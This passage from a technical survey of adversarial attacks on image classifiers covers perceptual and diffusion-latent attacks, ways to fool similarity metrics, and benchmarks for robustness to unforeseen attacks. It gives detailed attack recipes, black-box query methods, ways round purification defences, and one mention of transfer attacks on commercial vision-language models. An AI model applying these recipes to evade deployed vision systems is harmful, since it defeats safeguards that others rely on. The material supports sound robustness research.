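| stAdv | 17% | 34.7% | 37% | 55.4% |
| Recolouring | 42% | 30.8% | 75% | 71.1% |
| PPGD (0.5, 1) | 9% | 68.6% | 25% | 91.8% |
| LPA (0.5, 1) | 27% | 98.4% | 45% | 100.0% |

The two perceptual attacks were the most effective at a given level of visibility. The l_2 attack, the strongest of the others, reached 88.5% only at a limit where people noticed half of the changes. However, each attack was tested on a different network, so part of the gap may come from differences in how well training works against each attack.

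AlexNet's LPIPS distance also tracked visibility closely, with a correlation of 0.94. This correlation is based on averages over many images, so individual images inside the ball may still look changed. At the same limit of 0.5, people noticed LPA three times as often as PPGD. LPA may use more of the permitted distance, or it may be better at finding visible changes that add little to the AlexNet distance. Laidlaw and colleagues describe LPA as "imperceptible", which is too strong for images that people noticed in 27% of pairs.

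### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a classifier on attacks from the LPIPS ball. Laidlaw and colleagues hoped it would protect against many kinds of change at once, because different kinds of attack that people find about equally noticeable have similar LPIPS distances but very different pixel distances. An l_p ball large enough to cover all of them would be too large to train on.

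Training uses a faster version of LPA with ten steps, a penalty that grows during the search and no projection at the end. The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, at the medium limits from the human study. "All five" is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every one of the l_infinity, l_2, JPEG, stAdv and recolouring attacks.

| Trained against | No attack | l_infinity | l_2 | stAdv | All five | LPA |
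|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| l_2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| stAdv | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 65.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| LPIPS, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| LPIPS, bounded by AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

The most useful comparison is between the second and last rows. The AlexNet-bounded network matches the l_2-trained one on unaltered images and under both pixel attacks, but is 16 points more accurate under stAdv, which was not used in its training.

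On CIFAR-10, an AlexNet-bounded network kept 64.5% accuracy under stAdv, compared with 53.9% for the network trained on stAdv itself. The difference is probably due to the size of the training attacks, since accuracy rose to 76.1% when Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the stAdv limit in training. Protection against stAdv also depends heavily on the LPIPS limit used in training. Accuracy was 33.2% with a limit of 0.7, and Dai and colleagues report 5.8% with a limit of 0.5. Larger limits reduced accuracy on unaltered images, from 86.6% at 0.5 to 80.0% at 0.7 and 71.6% at 1.

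The test attacks were of types not used in training, but they weren't much larger than the training attacks. On CIFAR-10, their average AlexNet distance was 1.13, barely above the largest training limit. Dai and colleagues (2022) raise the related objection that the LPIPS attack already contains a large portion of the test attacks, so success against them isn't evidence of robustness to a stronger, unknown attacker.

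Training gives only weak protection, even against attacks within the training limit. The CIFAR-10 network trained at a limit of 1 had 9.8% accuracy under LPA with a limit of 0.5. The ten-step training attack probably misses many of the images that the full search finds. Variation regularisation, which penalises feature differences between altered versions of an image, raised accuracy under LPA from 9.8% to 30.8% but lowered accuracy under stAdv from 64.5% to 61.8%. With a training limit of 0.5, it raised accuracy under stAdv from 5.8% to 44.9% but lowered accuracy under l_infinity attacks from 38.8% to 31.4%.

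Kaufmann and colleagues later tested both methods on a 100-class subset of ImageNet-UA, their benchmark of attacks outside the l_p balls. Their UA2 score is the average accuracy under eight attacks, including Elastic. The best network trained on l_p attacks scored 22.6, compared with 26.2 for perceptual training and 29.5 for perceptual training with variation regularisation. But their appendix gives the l_p baseline as 25.0, which would reduce the advantage of perceptual training alone from 3.6 points to 1.2. Adding the regularisation lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 75.0% to 69.4%.

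### Limits on individual activations

LPIPS sums all feature changes into one distance. *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2022) instead gives each neuron its own limit. A fixed limit on activations worked badly in its tests, because the same numerical change can be trivial for one neuron and large for another. The method therefore records how each neuron's activation is distributed over the training images and lets the attacker move the activation by a fixed number of percentiles.

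Suppose a neuron's activations follow a standard normal distribution and an attack may shift each activation by at most 10 percentiles. An activation of 0 is at the 50th percentile, so it can move only between −0.25 and 0.25. An activation of 2 is near the 98th percentile, so it can fall to 1.16 or rise without limit. Xu and colleagues accept this loose bound on extreme values because they expect further increases in an already large activation to have little effect on the network.

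The layer must come before any step that sets negative activations to zero, which would hide changes among the negative values. It must also cover every path through the network, or the attacker could send changes through an unrestricted shortcut. The attack enforces the limits with a penalty that rises steeply as an activation approaches its bound.

One setting of the attack succeeded on 97% of images against an adversarially trained ResNet-152, and the largest change to any pixel in an image averaged about 56 levels. People asked to pick the fake from a pair of images wrongly chose the original 36% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A pixel attack limited to changes of about 5 levels was similarly hard to spot but succeeded only 37% of the time.

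Xu and colleagues also compare it with a style-based attack from 2021, which changes the mean and variance of the features inside an autoencoder and limits how far these statistics can move. They roughly correspond to an image's colours and textures. The style-based attack was about as hard to spot but succeeded on only 66% of images. It produces its images with a decoder, so it is an attack in a learned latent space, even though its limit applies to features.

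### Fooling the metric

LPIPS is itself a neural network, so an attacker may be able to fool it along with the classifier. It can fail by assigning a small distance to a visible change or a large distance to an invisible one.

*E-LPIPS* (2019) demonstrates both failures. In the first test, an optimiser pulled an image towards a completely different one while keeping the LPIPS distance small. In the second, it maximised the LPIPS distance within a small l_2 ball and found images that looked very similar to the original despite a large increase in distance. *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes the second failure for pixel changes of at most 0.05, or about 13 levels. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes can often reverse which of two images a metric rates as closer to a reference, and for this reason questions the use of LPIPS to limit attacks.

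If LPIPS underestimates visible changes, some successful attacks in a robustness test are easy to see and may even change the image's true label. If it overestimates invisible changes, the ball leaves out attacks that people wouldn't notice, and a network can look more robust than it is.

Self-bounded attacks may suffer from the second problem. Laidlaw and colleagues used LPA to attack one perceptually trained network, measuring distance with either the network's own features or AlexNet's. They set the limit at 0.25 for its own features and 0.5 for AlexNet's, because AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large. The network kept at least 39.6% accuracy under the self-bounded attack but only 2.4% under the strongest AlexNet-bounded one. A classifier computes its label from its own features, so limiting how much those features change probably limits how much its output can change.

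The human study partly answers the objection, because its images came from attacks optimised against the AlexNet limit. People noticed many of them, but far from all. Making a change visible doesn't help LPA fool the classifier, whereas the first test in *E-LPIPS* deliberately moves the image as far as possible. The study therefore supports LPIPS for these attacks, but doesn't establish that the whole ball is safe. The formula would let an attacker completely replace the features at 2.5% of the positions in every AlexNet layer and stay within a distance of 0.5. If a small detail in that area distinguishes two classes, the correct label could change.

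Another response is to build metrics that are harder to fool. *E-LPIPS* compares the images under many random transformations, so the same change has to fool the network under all of them. In the first test, the optimiser could move images only about a fifth as far from the original in l_2 distance as it could with LPIPS. *R-LPIPS* is another replacement for LPIPS designed to withstand adversarial changes.

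More recent work builds metrics on the features of adversarially robust networks. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* says that distances in such features agree better with human judgement and are harder to manipulate. It cites a 1-Lipschitz metric from 2024 with provable guarantees. If a feature map is 1-Lipschitz with respect to l_2 distance, the distance between two images' features is at most the l_2 distance between the images, so a tiny pixel change can't produce a huge perceptual distance. This rules out the second failure but not the first, because a large and visible pixel change may still barely change the features. A guarantee that large pixel changes always produce large perceptual distances would be undesirable, because the metric would then treat a one-pixel shift of a sharp picture as a large change.

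## Attacks in the latent space of diffusion models

Unlike most GANs, Stable Diffusion gives attackers a ready-made learned latent space that covers photographs of almost anything. Some attacks change only the code that its autoencoder assigns to a photograph, then decode the result. Others convert the code into a noisier version, change that version, and use the diffusion model to remove the noise.

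### The Latent Transfer Attack

The Latent Transfer Attack of Shaar and colleagues uses the autoencoder alone. It encodes a photograph at 256 by 256 pixels, which gives a code z₀ of 4,096 numbers, and then repeats the following loop 150 times, starting from z = z₀:

1. Decode z into an image.
2. Make four copies, each resized at random to between 224 and 288 pixels and cropped near the centre.
3. Compute L, the surrogate's average loss on the four copies.
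4. Compute P, the average amount by which pixel changes exceed 16/255. Changes within that budget count as zero.
5. Use Adam to adjust z so that L − 10P increases.
6. On every tenth pass, smooth the latent change z − z₀ with a small Gaussian kernel.

The random copies help the attack survive the target's preprocessing. Classifiers usually take smaller images than the decoder produces, so the image has to be resized, and an attack that works with one resizing method may fail with another.

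Each position in the code corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels. Smoothing keeps about 62% of the change at each position and adds shares of the changes at its eight neighbours. This suppresses isolated spikes that would decode into visible artefacts. The last smoothing comes after the last Adam step, so the optimiser can't compensate for it.

This attack keeps a pixel budget, which many latent attacks drop. It applies a penalty for exceeding the budget instead of clipping the image, because clipping and encoding again would disturb the latent code. The penalty is weak: if every pixel value exceeded the 16-level budget by another 16 levels, it would be only about 0.63. Halving the surrogate's probability for the correct label raises the loss by 0.69, which more than offsets that penalty.

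### Transfer to other models

Shaar and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, using the convolutional networks ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and VGG-16 as surrogates. The targets were five convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate.

The table shows success rates with the ResNet-50 surrogate. P2FA and BFA are pixel attacks that disrupt a network's internal features, and GI-FGSM is a simpler pixel attack. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced DiffAttack, which works through the denoising process.

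| Attack | Four other convolutional networks | Four transformers | ViT-B/16 alone | All nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Transfer Attack | 90.9% | 86.5% | 71.3% | 89.9% |
| P2FA | 94.5% | 68.1% | 39.4% | 83.4% |
| BFA | 91.6% | 72.8% | 49.5% | 82.7% |
| GI-FGSM | 62.9% | 29.6% | 15.7% | 52.2% |
| DiffAttack | 50.0% | 41.9% | 29.4% | 51.1% |

The last column includes ResNet-50 itself. On the eight unseen models alone, the latent attack averages 88.7% and P2FA 81.3%. The whole advantage comes from the transformers, because P2FA does better on all four other convolutional networks.

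With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the latent attack averages 92.4% over the nine targets, and the best baseline averages 90.6%. With VGG-16, the averages are 98.4% and 79.3%. Shaar and colleagues used a single random seed, so they didn't measure how much the results vary between runs. Such variation could explain the 1.8-point gap with ResNet-152, but it is unlikely to explain the 21.8-point gap on ViT-B/16.

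### How far the pixels move

Shaar and colleagues don't report how many images exceed the pixel budget, but their image-quality figures imply that violations are common. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) falls logarithmically as the mean squared pixel change grows. An image whose pixel values all change by at most 16 levels has a PSNR of at least 24.05 decibels. The latent attack averages 22.3 with the ResNet-50 surrogate and 18.8 with VGG-16, which correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 20 and 29 levels. P2FA averages 26.9 with ResNet-50, which corresponds to about 11.5 levels.

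The latent attack therefore changes the pixels considerably more than the pixel attacks it outperforms, and its best transfer result comes with its largest pixel changes. Part of the change is reconstruction error, since encoding and decoding a photograph with no attack changes its pixels by about 13 levels on the same measure.

Shaar and colleagues also tested the components separately with the ResNet-50 surrogate:

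| Version | Average success | PSNR (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode only | 10.2% | 26.0 | 0.12 |
| Latent optimisation only | 96.8% | 19.9 | 0.37 |
| Optimisation and pixel penalty | 96.5% | 20.2 | 0.36 |
| Optimisation and random copies | 98.1% | 19.3 | 0.39 |
| Optimisation and smoothing | 82.0% | 23.0 | 0.20 |
| Full attack | 89.9% | 22.3 | 0.23 |

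The penalty has hardly any effect. Changing the budget from 4 to 32 levels also barely affected average success, which stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%. A real limit would have made the attack much weaker at 4 levels. In practice, smoothing and the number of steps control the size of the change.

### Searching through the denoising process

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy code z_t. The share of the original signal, ᾱ_t, falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level t rises. If e is the predicted noise, a step of DDIM, a common deterministic sampler, first estimates the clean code and then adds back slightly less noise:

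ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · e) / √ᾱ_t

z_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · ẑ₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · e

For example, suppose one entry of z_t is 1.1, the predicted noise is 0.5 and ᾱ_t is 0.64. The clean estimate is (1.1 − 0.6 · 0.5)/0.8 = 1.0. If ᾱ_{t−1} is 0.81, the next value is 0.9 · 1.0 + 0.44 · 0.5, or about 1.12.

To attack a particular photograph, the attacker needs a noisy code that the sampler will turn back into that photograph. DDIM inversion finds one by running the sampler's update rule in reverse. An exact reversal would need the noise prediction for the next, noisier code, which isn't available yet, so inversion uses the prediction for the current code. This causes small errors that accumulate over many steps.

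DiffAttack inverts only the last five of twenty denoising steps and then optimises the noisy code for 30 iterations. It sets no hard limit on the change. Besides the surrogate's loss, its objective has two terms based on attention maps, which record how the diffusion model relates parts of its input:

- One term spreads the model's attention to the class name evenly over the image, so that the model no longer focuses on the object. Chen and colleagues treat the diffusion model as a second surrogate and hope that misleading it will improve transfer.
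- The other keeps the relations between parts of the image close to their original values, which preserves the layout.

Inverting more steps gives the attacker more freedom but distorts the image more. Chen and colleagues measured image quality with FID, the distance between the feature statistics of two sets of images, where lower is better. Their unaltered photographs scored 57.8. Without the layout term, attacked images scored 97.9 after ten inverted steps and 66.7 after five. Adding the layout term and a more accurate reconstruction lowered the score to 62.3.

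### The memory problem

Backpropagating through a denoising sequence requires the activations from every run of the network, which may not fit in a graphics card's memory. Attackers have dealt with this in several ways.

ACA, a content-based attack from 2023, inverts the photograph into latent variables and changes them. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of such attacks, describes ACA as a search along a low-dimensional manifold in the diffusion model's latent space. ACA saves memory with a "skip gradient", which replaces the derivative of the whole denoising process with a constant. If the attack then normalises the gradient and uses only its signs, the constant has no effect on the steps, so the attack moves the noisy latent variables in the direction that would be best for the clean ones.

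In *SCA*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024) considered this approximation too crude for their attack, which takes only 10 to 20 denoising steps. They instead estimated the effect of denoising by making small random changes to the noisy code and comparing the outputs. With a ViT surrogate, this method fooled four unseen networks 56.7% of the time on average, compared with 23.5% for the skip gradient.

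SCA also replaces the inversion. It creates an independently noised copy of the photograph at every noise level and records the extra noise needed to get from each copy to the next cleaner one. Replaying this noise reproduces the original code exactly, and the attack changes only the starting point. A vision-language model writes a detailed caption to guide the denoising. SCA took 9.9 seconds per image, versus 125.3 for ACA.

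Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, treat similarity to the original and attack success as conflicting preferences. An attack that optimises both together can raise its success by spoiling the image, so their method, APA, works in two stages. The first trains a small add-on to the diffusion model's weights on only the photograph under attack, so that denoising tends to reproduce that photograph even when the noisy code is altered. The second optimises the noisy code within a fixed distance of its starting value. It also adds the surrogate's gradient during the final denoising steps, and averages the loss over the model's intermediate estimates of the clean image to reduce overfitting to the surrogate.

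APA has one version that uses the skip gradient and another that uses gradient checkpointing, which discards most activations and recomputes them when needed. Checkpointing gives the actual gradient but requires extra computation.

### Querying the target during denoising

In November 2026, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, removed the surrogate altogether. Their attack inverts the last five of twenty steps, as DiffAttack does, but it asks the target itself for class probabilities. Let S(z) be the logarithm of the target's probability for its most likely wrong class when it sees the image decoded from z. The strongest version without extra guidance estimates the gradient from q random directions u_k:

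g = (1/q) Σ (S(z + ηu_k) − S(z)) / η · u_k

It changes the code according to the signs of g, by at most 0.1 per entry, and then runs the next denoising step. It searches at six points, with up to 120 queries at each, or up to 720 per image.

The table shows average accuracy over eleven undefended ImageNet classifiers, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. For the transfer attacks, each target's accuracy is averaged over attacks that use each of the other models as the surrogate.

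| Attack | Average accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| PI-FGSM (pixels) | 44.3% | 94.0 |
| S²I-FGSM (pixels) | 41.9% | 77.2 |
| NCF (colours) | 58.4% | 67.6 |
| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 65.4 |
| ACA | 38.6% | 64.8 |
| APA, skip gradient | 28.0% | 65.2 |
| APA, checkpointing | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Score-based attack, 720 queries | 12.1% | 59.6 |

The actual gradient made APA about ten points stronger but worsened its FID, which fits the conflict that Jiang and colleagues describe.

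The last row isn't directly comparable, because the transfer attacks have no access to the target's outputs. Queries also improve image quality, because the score-based attack stops each search as soon as the target misclassifies the image, while a transfer attack has no feedback to determine when to stop.

One variant also steers the denoising towards the class that the target model currently scores second highest. With the strongest steering, accuracy fell to 6.1% but FID rose to 67.4, and Chen, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the image can take on features of the competing class. Steering without changing the latent variables left ResNet-50 85.2% accurate, so the latent search accounts for nearly all of the attack's effect.

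### Low frequencies and transfer

Low-frequency changes vary slowly across an image, as a soft shadow does, while high-frequency changes look like grain. Shaar and colleagues argue that their decoder favours low-frequency changes, and that these changes transfer better because they disturb features that different architectures share. In their analysis of 100 images, the latent attack concentrated its pixel changes in low frequencies more than any baseline did.

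The results for DiffAttack partly support this explanation. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, Chen and colleagues report that four transformers averaged 46.8% accuracy under DiffAttack and 60.2% under S²I-FGSM, the strongest pixel attack for that surrogate. On three older convolutional networks, the pixel attack was stronger, leaving 11.5% accuracy compared with 26.1% for DiffAttack. The pattern was the same with Swin-B, a transformer, as the surrogate. DiffAttack's advantage therefore seems to depend on the target network, not on whether the surrogate and target are different kinds of network. Perhaps the older networks are more sensitive to fine texture, which pixel attacks add in large amounts.

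Other results don't fit a simple link between low frequencies and transfer. Smoothing the latent change should lower its frequency, yet it reduced transfer from 96.8% to 82.0% in the component tests. This doesn't refute the explanation, because smoothing also makes the change smaller, but it suggests that size matters a great deal. NCF alters an image's colours, presumably with little fine detail, yet it transfers worse than both pixel attacks in the November 2026 comparison.

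Zheng, who optimised Stable Diffusion codes without a pixel limit, also had mixed results. With a ConvNeXt surrogate, the latent attack reduced average accuracy on three other models to 39.9%, compared with 53.3% for PGD with a budget of 10 levels. With a ViT surrogate, the latent attack reduced average accuracy to 67.0% and PGD reduced it to 75.1%, but the fast gradient sign method, which usually produces grainy noise, reduced it further, to 62.7%.

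Shaar and colleagues show that low-frequency changes can transfer very well to transformers, but their evidence doesn't separate the effect of frequency from that of size. A direct test would compare latent and pixel attacks with the same total pixel change, or filter a pixel attack to the same frequencies as the latent one, but the paper reports neither.

There is less evidence for models that process both images and text. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, June 2026) lists ten diffusion-related papers on vision-language models, but only two of the attacks steer or differentiate through the diffusion model. AdvDiffVLM adds gradient estimates from several surrogate models during denoising. It works against open models and commercial systems such as GPT-4V, and runs five to ten times faster than earlier transfer attacks. The other attack changes Stable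 Diffusion's attention activations and transfers between four models for image retrieval and question answering. Neither paper tests whether low frequencies are the reason these attacks transfer.

### Purification defences

Before an image is classified, DiffPure, the best-known purification defence, adds some noise to it and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, which should also remove the adversarial pattern. This process may remove less from images that already come from a decoder or a denoising process.

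With the ResNet-50 surrogate, the attack of Shaar and colleagues still succeeded on 63.9% of images after DiffPure, compared with 35.5% for DiffAttack and 29.4% for the best pixel attack. Against HGD, a network trained to remove adversarial noise, it succeeded on 91.3%, compared with 77.4% for the best baseline. The two latent attacks also changed the pixels most, so the size of the changes may again explain part of the difference in success rates.

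Chen and colleagues measured how much accuracy DiffPure restored on Inception-v3 by purifying the attacked images. It restored 13.9 points after DiffAttack and between 21.5 and 55.5 points after five pixel attacks. NCF, which doesn't use a diffusion model, resisted purification almost as well as DiffAttack, with a recovery of 14.8 points. But accuracy after purification was lower for PI-FGSM (21.5%) than for DiffAttack (27.8%), because PI-FGSM had reduced accuracy to zero beforehand and DiffAttack had reduced it to 13.9%, though PI-FGSM's images had a much worse FID.

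None of these attacks accounted for the purifier when computing the image. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe a different attack, also named DiffAttack, that does so by backpropagating through the purifier in segments to save memory. It lowered the accuracy of purified classifiers by about 20 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, within the usual pixel budgets. A pixel attack can therefore also get past purification if the attacker accounts for the purifier.

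### Meaning at equal success

To test fairly whether latent attacks preserve meaning better than pixel attacks, we need to compare attacks that are equally successful. The user study by Shaar and colleagues includes a nearly matched pair. With the ResNet-50 surrogate, the latent attack DiffAttack fooled the eight unseen models 45.9% of the time on average, and the pixel attack GI-FGSM 46.2%. People judged 57.0% of DiffAttack's images to be unmodified originals, compared with 19.2% of GI-FGSM's and 91.5% of the real originals. The study had only eight participants and 50 images per method, but the difference between the attacks is large.

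The Latent Transfer Attack did not share this advantage. People took 19.0% of its images for originals, about the same as for GI-FGSM and somewhat more than the 11.5% for P2FA. Its average LPIPS distance of 0.235 is almost the same as P2FA's 0.232. Its benefit to an attacker is more transfer at a similar level of visible damage.

*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on detectors of AI-made images at similar SSIM rather than similar success rates. SSIM measures local structural similarity, and identical images score 1. At an SSIM of about 0.78, the latent attack transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 every time, while a conventional pixel attack with a budget of 8/255 and an SSIM of 0.79 succeeded on 15.4% of images. However, the latent attack gradually increases its radius to limit distortion, so the gap may not come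 from the latent space alone. The correct label can't change in any attack that disguises AI-made images, because they are still AI-made, so the experiment doesn't test whether the attack preserves an image's meaning.

These comparisons all measure appearance or similarity. None of them had people say what the image shows, although an attack can change its content. In an example from Pan and colleagues, ACA removed a woman sitting in a sled, and in one from Zheng, DiffAttack completely changed a vegetable in the middle of the picture. Pan and colleagues also found that ACA's images scored higher than the untouched photographs on several automatic ratings of image quality, but were further from their originals than the images from any of the nine other attacks, with an LPIPS distance of 0.60.

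SCA's distance was only 0.14, although it was no less successful than ACA. Pan and colleagues report a higher average success rate for SCA, but only SCA's average includes the surrogate model. On unseen models alone, SCA averaged 54.5% to 59.3%, depending on the surrogate, and ACA averaged 54.4% to 59.5%. Both attacks search Stable Diffusion's latent space, so the large difference in similarity must come from the inversion, the captions and the way each attack searches.

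## How the strength of these attacks is judged

Success rates alone aren't enough to rank these attacks, because their limits are measured in different units. An elastic attack might let each pixel take its value from up to one pixel away, a pixel attack might change brightness by up to 8/255, and a latent attack might move a latent code by up to 0.5. If one attack fools a network on 90% of images and another on 60%, the first may be a more dangerous kind of change, or it may just have had a looser limit.

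### Normalising by what training can achieve

In the early version of their study, Kang and colleagues measure each attack against the best defence they had, adversarial training. The Adversarial Training Accuracy, ATA(A, ε), is the highest accuracy that any network trained against attack A reaches when A is applied at size ε. The training attack may have a different size, because that sometimes works better.

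On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training accuracy (ATA) is 57.0 for Elastic with a limit of 8 pixels, 59.1 for an l_2 attack of size 2,400 (with pixel values from 0 to 255), 56.4 for an l_1 attack of size 306,000, and 59.5 for Snow at size 4. By this measure, the four attacks are about equally hard to withstand, which is not apparent from their raw sizes.

The Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) of a network then compares its accuracy with ATA over six sizes of the attack:

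UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

For example, suppose a network's accuracies at the six sizes are 80, 70, 50, 25, 10 and 5, which add up to 240. If the ATA values are 85, 82, 76, 67, 45 and 15, they add up to 370, and the UAR is 65.

The mUAR is the mean of six UAR scores, for the l_1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor attacks. Kang and colleagues leave out l_infinity and l_2 because defenders usually train on them, and ask defenders not to train on the other six.

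Because UAR adds up accuracies before dividing, the small sizes dominate it. Elastic's six ATA values total 402.3, and the 16-pixel limit contributes only 22.5 of that. A network that matched the best networks at the other five sizes but got every image wrong at 16 pixels would still score 94. For JPEG, total failure at the largest size would lower the score by only 0.3.

ATA also mixes the strength of an attack with how easily a network can learn to resist it. When the size of Fog rises from 2,048 to 8,192, ATA falls only from 68.4 to 64.7, which makes Fog look mild. Yet Fog was the only attack in mUAR against which l_2 training did not substantially improve robustness. Networks seem to learn to resist Fog easily when they train on it, but have difficulty resisting it otherwise. Kang and colleagues also recommend using the ATA values of a ResNet-50 for every architecture, so a larger network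 could score above 100 just by being a better classifier.

### Choosing the distortion sizes

UAR averages over six sizes because the choice of a single size can determine the conclusion. The l_2-trained network withstood Elastic only at small sizes, so testing only those sizes would have suggested that l_2 training protects against warping.

The rule that Kang and colleagues use for picking the sizes has four steps:

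1. Find the largest size at which an adversarially trained network is still nearly as accurate as an ordinary network without an attack (on the ImageNet subset, within 3 points of 87%). This is the minimum.
2. Find the smallest size that pushes an adversarially trained network below 25%, or that produces images which confuse people. This is the maximum.
3. Starting from the minimum, keep doubling the size until it reaches the maximum, and compute ATA each time.
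4. Keep the six sizes whose ATA values are closest, in total absolute difference, to those of the l_infinity attack at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels. Those values are 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1 and 12.9.

For Gabor, the third step gives ten candidates from 6.25 to 3,200, and the fourth keeps 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600. Choosing sizes this way gives each attack a similar mix of easy and hard ones. Otherwise, an attack with five tiny sizes and one large one would look weak. The match can still be poor. ATA at Fog's largest size is 64.7, compared with 12.9 for l_infinity.

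When people inspect the images to judge an attack, how distorted they look depends on how robust the attacked network is. Kang and colleagues point out in their announcement of the work that an attack with a large budget uses all of it only against a strong defence. A budget that produces badly distorted images on a robust network may therefore produce harmless-looking ones on an undefended network.

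### What the 48 networks showed

The table gives results for some of the 48 adversarially trained networks, with an ordinary network for comparison. The training limits are on the 0–255 scale.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | UAR for l_infinity | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l_infinity, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l_infinity, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| l_infinity, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
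| l_infinity, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l_2, 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| l_2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| l_2, 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Raising the l_infinity training limit from 8 to 32 increased the l_infinity score from 82.6 to 88.1 but lowered mUAR from 42.2 to 31.8. Someone who tested only with l_infinity attacks would have chosen the network trained at 32, which generalises worse. Kang and colleagues conclude that these networks fit l_infinity distortions at the expense of robustness to other attacks.

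Some of the fall in mUAR may reflect lower accuracy on unaltered images. If mUAR had fallen in proportion to that accuracy, it would have dropped to about 37, so the lower accuracy could explain nearly half of the loss. But the l_2-trained networks lost even more of that accuracy between limits of 1,200 and 4,800, and their mUAR rose.

Training on l_infinity and l_2 attacks together took twice as much computation as training on l_2 attacks alone, and raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9. By comparison, networks tested on the same attack they were trained on all scored above 80.

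Mean accuracy over several attacks also doesn't show whether they fool the network on the same images. Suppose a network is 60% accurate under each of two attacks. An attacker who can choose between them leaves 60% of images correctly classified if both attacks fool the network on the same images, but only 20% if they never fool it on the same image. Dai and colleagues therefore report union accuracy, the share of images that a network gets right under every attack in a set. In their 2025 experiments, penalising the distance between a network's outputs for the original and the attacked image raised union accuracy over l_2, stAdv and recolouring attacks by about 5.5 percentage points.

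### The simpler score of 2023

The final version of the study drops the normalisation. Its Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy, UA2, is a plain average over eight attacks at one fixed size each:

UA2 = [Acc(A₁, ε₁) + … + Acc(A₈, ε₈)] / 8

The attacks are JPEG, Elastic, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel, Snow and Gabor. Kaufmann and colleagues define low, medium and high sizes for each and normally report results at the medium size.

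UA2 is much easier to use. It needs eight attack runs per network instead of 36, and it doesn't require training reference networks against every attack, which would take a great deal of computation on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It can also be read directly as an average accuracy. But it doesn't show how much robustness was achievable, and because each attack is run at only one size, it can't distinguish a network that fails just beyond that size from one that stays accurate at much larger sizes.

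The attacks on which networks differ most also have the most effect on how they compare in a plain average. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend l_2 training over l_infinity training because it gave a ResNet-50 a UA2 of 13.9 instead of 10.0. The whole difference comes from the JPEG attack, on which the l_2-trained network had 39.7% accuracy and the l_infinity-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4% respectively. These two UA2 scores are therefore weak support for the recommendation, though it may still be right, since l_2 training also led in the 2019 study.

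### How hard the attack searched

A network's true robust accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. Accuracy under a given attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better search might find perturbations that the attack missed.

The measured strength of an attack can depend heavily on the search method. Kaufmann and colleagues found that average accuracy under attack was 7.2% when they searched with gradients and 74.1% when they used a random search that tried 1,000 settings per image. Engstrom and colleagues found that gradients were the weaker search for rotations and shifts, but their attack had only three latent variables, so a grid could cover nearly all the possible settings.

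The simplest check on a gradient search is to run it for more steps. Another is to restart it from other random points, since a search can get stuck at a poor peak. Kaufmann and colleagues ran their attacks with five random seeds and found that UA2 had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.04 for an l_2-trained one. The scores are therefore reproducible, but restarts could still find stronger attacks. If each run fooled the model on a random half of the images, accuracy would be close to 50% in every run, but an attacker who made five runs and kept the best result for each image would leave only about 3% correct.

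More steps and restarts may not help if the network's gradients are uninformative, a problem known as gradient masking. A typical symptom is accuracy that barely falls as the allowed perturbation grows, as happened with DINOv2 under pixel PGD. A better-tuned search removed most of this apparent robustness. On its own, the first part of AutoAttack, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, lowered the large model's accuracy at 4/255 from 15.3% to 0.8%.

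A defence that adds a processing step should be tested with an adaptive attack, which includes that step in its calculations. The blurring that seemed to repair stAdv images failed when Xiao and colleagues included the blur in the network they attacked. For the same reason, Kaufmann and colleagues require any defence tested on their benchmark to let the attacker compute gradients.

Random distortions of the same kind and size give a useful baseline. The table shows UA2 for several ResNet-50s, first with random values for the latent variables and then with optimised ones. AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup are forms of data augmentation.

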